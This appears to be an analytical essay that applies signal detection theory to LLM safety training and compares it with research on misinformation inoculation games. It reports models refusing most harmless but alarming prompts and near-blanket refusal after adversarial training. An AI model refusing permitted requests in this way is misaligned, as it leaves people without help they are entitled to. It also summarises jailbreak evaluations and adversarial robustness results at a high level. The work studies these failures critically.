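Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates better judgement from blanket refusal. An operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. An operator who reported more blips caught more aircraft but also raised more false alarms, without being any better at telling aircraft from noise.

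For a model, let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless requests it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and is 0 if the model can't do so at all. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model refuses. It is 0 when the two kinds of error are equally common and negative when the model leans towards refusing.

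Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its c is 0.22. After more safety training, it refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Now d′ is 2.05 − 0 = 2.05, and c is −1.03. The attack success rate has fallen from 20% to 2% because the model's criterion has shifted towards refusal, but the model is no better at telling the requests apart.

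A developer may still want that change. In theory, a model should refuse when the evidence favours harm by more than a factor of

[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a wrong refusal / cost of wrongly helping]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in 100 is harmful and wrongly helping is 99 times as costly as wrongly refusing, the factor is 1, which corresponds to a c of 0. For help with a dangerous pathogen the cost is far higher, and many needless refusals could be worth it. For milder harms they may not be. Among 10,000 alarming requests of which 100 are harmful, the change in the example would stop 18 more harmful requests and turn away 3,960 more harmless ones.

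Some earlier results look different when recalculated this way. The table uses figures from Kanaan and colleagues' experiment on false notices and Irpan and colleagues' consistency training.

| Model and condition | H (%) | F (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, unrelated text | 71 | 11 | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, warning | 93 | 52 | 1.43 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on activations | 61.9 | 11.7 | 1.49 | 0.44 |
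| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on responses | 94.3 | 24.5 | 2.27 | −0.45 |

The warning about misleading information seems to have reduced harmful actions entirely by making the model more reluctant to act. If anything, the model became worse at telling false notices from genuine ones. In the second pair, the model trained on responses refused needlessly about twice as often as the one trained on activations, yet it had the higher d′, meaning it was better at distinguishing what it should refuse from what it shouldn't. Needless refusals are a drawback, but they don't by themselves show that a model has worse judgement.

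These figures are rough because the formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for harmful and harmless requests follows two normal curves of equal width, which nobody can check from a single pair of percentages. Irpan and colleagues also used jailbreaks in the harmful requests but not in the harmless ones, so a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak would score well too.

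Deliberative alignment reduced both successful jailbreaks and over-refusal. A stricter threshold for refusing can't explain both, because it would reduce jailbreaks but increase over-refusal. The result is therefore better evidence for training on reasons than a low attack success rate alone would be.

### Whether inoculation makes people more discerning

Psychologists have had the same argument about inoculation with *Bad News*, the fake-news game that Maertens and colleagues studied, and a similar game called *Go Viral!*. Early evaluations mostly tested whether players found false headlines less believable after playing, and on the whole they did. But players who had become suspicious of all news would also find false headlines less believable. Some of the evaluations collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis.

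Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on these games. Players had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the researchers treated each point in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "false" and plotted the two error rates as a curve. The area under this curve measures discrimination without assuming normal distributions, and it is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

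In one experiment, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.88 both before and after people played *Bad News*, but a measure of bias that runs from −1 to 1 moved from −0.16 to 0.14, towards calling everything false. Across all the experiments, the games improved discrimination by 0.08 standard deviations more than playing Tetris or doing nothing, a difference well within chance (p = 0.606). They increased suspicion by 0.41 standard deviations more (p = 0.012). The estimate for discrimination is imprecise because there were only five control groups, and an improvement of almost 0.4 standard deviations would still fit the data.

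Other researchers then collected new data. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reported four replications that used more true tweets than the original study. Playing *Bad News* made people more suspicious but improved their discrimination little or not at all. In an earlier Indian study, discrimination had improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination (0.04) or bias (0.10). A sample of that size could easily miss a very small benefit.

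Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. This result directly contradicts the earlier reanalysis.

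However, Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it. Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and came to the opposite conclusion, that inoculation made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. Paying participants did improve their ability to tell the two apart, without changing how strict they were.

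The disagreement probably comes from which experiments each analysis included and which headlines those experiments used. Each side had more than 30,000 participants, so a lack of data can't explain it. Whether inoculation improves judgement is therefore still open, and the answer may differ between games, videos and McGuire's original refutations. McGuire's experiments can't settle the question because they measured only whether people kept a belief, not whether they gave up a false one.

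Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* might not improve players' ability to tell true news from false because it teaches them to spot misinformation but teaches little about recognising true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches, such as polarised coverage, also appear in reputable newspapers. If they are right, a model trained only on attacks and refusals could have a similar problem. It would learn the features of harmful requests without learning which of them also appear in harmless ones.

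### Training on personality instead of harm

*Latent Personality Alignment*, published in May 2026, describes an attempt to train a model without harmful examples. The training data is 66 short statements, mostly in the style of a personality questionnaire. The model learns to agree with 45 that describe desirable traits, such as being cooperative and following rules, and to disagree with 21 that describe undesirable ones, such as malice and flattery. The method is latent adversarial training, with disturbances that push the model towards the wrong answer about itself. The usual version uses thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals.

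On the embeddedness view, this should work, since a model with a firmly kind and careful character should refuse to help with harm. The table compares the method with ordinary latent adversarial training, averaging attack success over plain harmful requests and five jailbreak methods.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | Score on ordinary harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 20.8 | 99 |
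| | Traits | 2.3 | 99 |
| | Harmful requests | 1.3 | 92 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 17.2 | 78 |
| | Traits | 14.3 | 79 |
| | Traits, tuned for resistance | 7.5 | 60 |
| | Harmful requests | 0.2 | 13 |

Training Llama 3 on 66 statements worked almost as well as training it on thousands of harmful requests, and did not make it worse at handling ordinary harmless ones. The 66 statements also cut the average failure rate on six other collections of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%. The same training barely helped Llama 2. A version tuned for resistance did better but refused many more harmless requests. Llama 2 trained on harmful requests came close to blanket refusal, since it stopped nearly every attack but scored only 13% on ordinary harmless requests.

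To check whether the traits themselves mattered, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 3 to agree with the undesirable statements and disagree with the desirable ones. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request succeeded against this reversed model 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the untreated model and 6% for the one trained normally. The reversed model was only one or two points worse than the untreated one against two jailbreak methods, and it was somewhat better against a computer search for adversarial text (20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27%). Reversing the traits removed most of the benefit, but it did not reliably make the model easier to attack than the untreated one.

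*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), an extended study from July, complicates this further. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and trained the standard version only to disagree with undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". They trained other versions on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers, or traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. These other versions all eventually reached a low attack success rate, but their general ability collapsed. When the researchers compared versions at the point where plain harmful requests succeeded no more than 5% of the time, the standard version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short general knowledge test.

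The content of the traits therefore seems to matter more for keeping the model useful than for making it resist. This is hard to reconcile with the embeddedness view, because a model that has learned to endorse insulting people has nothing in its character that would lead it to refuse a harmful request. The mechanical view fits the result better. Forcing a model to give a fixed answer under heavy disturbance may suppress harmful output whatever the answer is, and a badly damaged model may be unable to help usefully with any request, harmful or not. Relevant, consistent traits may just be a way to suppress harmful output with less damage to the model.

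Merzouk and colleagues ruled out the refusal wording in their training prompt as the explanation for the effect. The prompt told the model that it could decline a question that conflicted with its values and supplied a stock refusal to use. No other text in the training resembled a refusal, but when they removed this wording, plain harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

### Harmless requests that look alarming

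The May study also tested Llama 3 on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, selected because widely used models often refuse them. The model refused 97.3% of them after training on traits and 99.6% after ordinary latent adversarial training. *Latent Personality Alignment* presents the lower rate as better calibration, but both models refused almost everything in the set.

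The study doesn't report how many of the alarming but harmless prompts Llama 3 refused before training, so we can't tell how much of the 97.3% refusal rate the training caused. Training raised the share of plain harmful requests it refused from 83% to 95%. Under signal detection theory, if the model's ability to tell harmful requests from these alarming but harmless prompts (d′) had stayed the same, it would have refused about 89% of the harmless ones before training. If it refused fewer than that, training made it worse at telling the two apart.

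The choice of harmless prompts can reverse the conclusion. On ordinary harmless requests, the model scored 99% before and after training. If the remaining 1% were refusals, d′ rose from about 3.3 to 4.0. With harmless prompts that sounded alarming, d′ after training was slightly negative, because the model refused them more often than it refused openly harmful requests. The model could evidently still tell a recipe from instructions for a bomb, but it treated a question about storing poisons safely much like one about using them on someone. Psychologists had the same difficulty when the true headlines in an experiment were much easier to judge than the false ones.

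The July study provides the missing comparison, though for a different model. Untreated Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the same prompts. Training on traits raised this to 66%, while ordinary latent adversarial training raised it to 99%. Merzouk and colleagues reasoned that if training on traits worked only by making the model more reluctant, refusals of harmless prompts should rise in proportion to the fall in attack success. They concluded that this had not happened, but acknowledged that the 13-point increase is a real drawback.

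A change in criterion large enough to raise refusals of harmless prompts from 53% to 66% would raise an 80% refusal rate on harmful requests to only about 88%. But training on traits brought attack success close to zero across plain requests and five jailbreak methods. Greater reluctance can therefore explain only part of the gain, if the equal-width assumption roughly holds.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model judges disguised requests well, because nobody tested harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. A model that had learned to refuse strange strings of characters or elaborate role-play would stop those attacks, but it would also refuse a novelist with a legitimate story. It's also unclear why the trained Qwen refused 66% of the alarming prompts while the trained Llama 3 refused 97.3%, since the studies used different models and different sets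 of statements.

A better test would repeatedly send a model matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each in plain wording and in every disguise. Each request would be rated by how often the model refused it. Researchers could use these ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve without relying on a single cut-off or assuming normal distributions.

### Resisting good arguments as well as bad ones

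Arguments can help a model as well as mislead it. A user who points out a bug or quotes a reliable source is trying to change the model's answer, just as a manipulator is. Judging resistance therefore takes two measures, the share of misleading arguments a model rejects and the share of sound arguments it rejects. A model that never changes its answer rejects every argument, which gives it a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

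Most experiments on resistance measure only H. In Huang and colleagues' training against persuasion, every example ended with the model keeping its answer. A model that ignored its user completely would have scored at least as well as GPT-4o-mini did, so the experiment can't show whether the training taught the model to recognise bad arguments or to disregard all arguments. Making models more stubborn might reduce their tendency to overreact to contrary advice, but it would also make their mistakes harder to correct.

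In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had models discuss questions with each other and branched the conversations into trees to see which replies led to right answers and which to wrong ones. They then used preference training to favour the better replies, which sometimes meant resisting persuasion and sometimes accepting it. Models trained only to resist became poor at accepting corrections, while those trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion.

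Balanced training also made the models better debate partners. Without it, when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. With it, the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's performance. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and answered trivia and common-sense questions, and none of the persuasion concerned dangerous requests.

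Kanaan and colleagues applied a similar balance to actions by training models on equal numbers of false and genuine notices. If genuine requests that the model mishandled count as refusals, Gemma 2 9B had a d′ of about 2.0 after this training when it rated credibility first, compared with about 0.2 for a control version trained only on genuine notices. The balanced version was more cautious, but most of its improvement came from telling the two kinds of notice apart. This fits Seabrooke and colleagues' suggestion that people need practice with true news as well as false, although Kanaan and colleagues did not train a version on false notices alone.

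Refusals are harder to balance than factual answers. A trivia question has a right answer that researchers can check and good arguments support. Whether a model should help with a dangerous request often depends on who is asking and why, which the model usually can't verify. If two people with opposite intentions send identical messages, no training can teach the model to tell them apart. The developer can only choose how cautious the model should be, or give it evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified professional account.
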